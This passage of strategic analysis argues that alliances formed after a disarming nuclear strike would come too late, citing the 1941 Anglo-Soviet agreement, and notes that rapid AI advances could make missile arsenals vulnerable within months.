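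Governments can form alliances within weeks when they have to, but a nuclear power that discovered its weakness during a disarming strike would have about half an hour to find allies. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a mutual assistance agreement on July 12, 1941, less than three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had that time because the Red Army was still fighting and had enough territory behind it to retreat and rebuild.

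A coalition would also come too late if AI improved so fast that both arsenals became vulnerable within months. The two governments might agree on an alliance but have no time to move submarines or connect radars. The same would be true if new software let the United States find their missiles without building anything they could see, because they might not look for allies at all.
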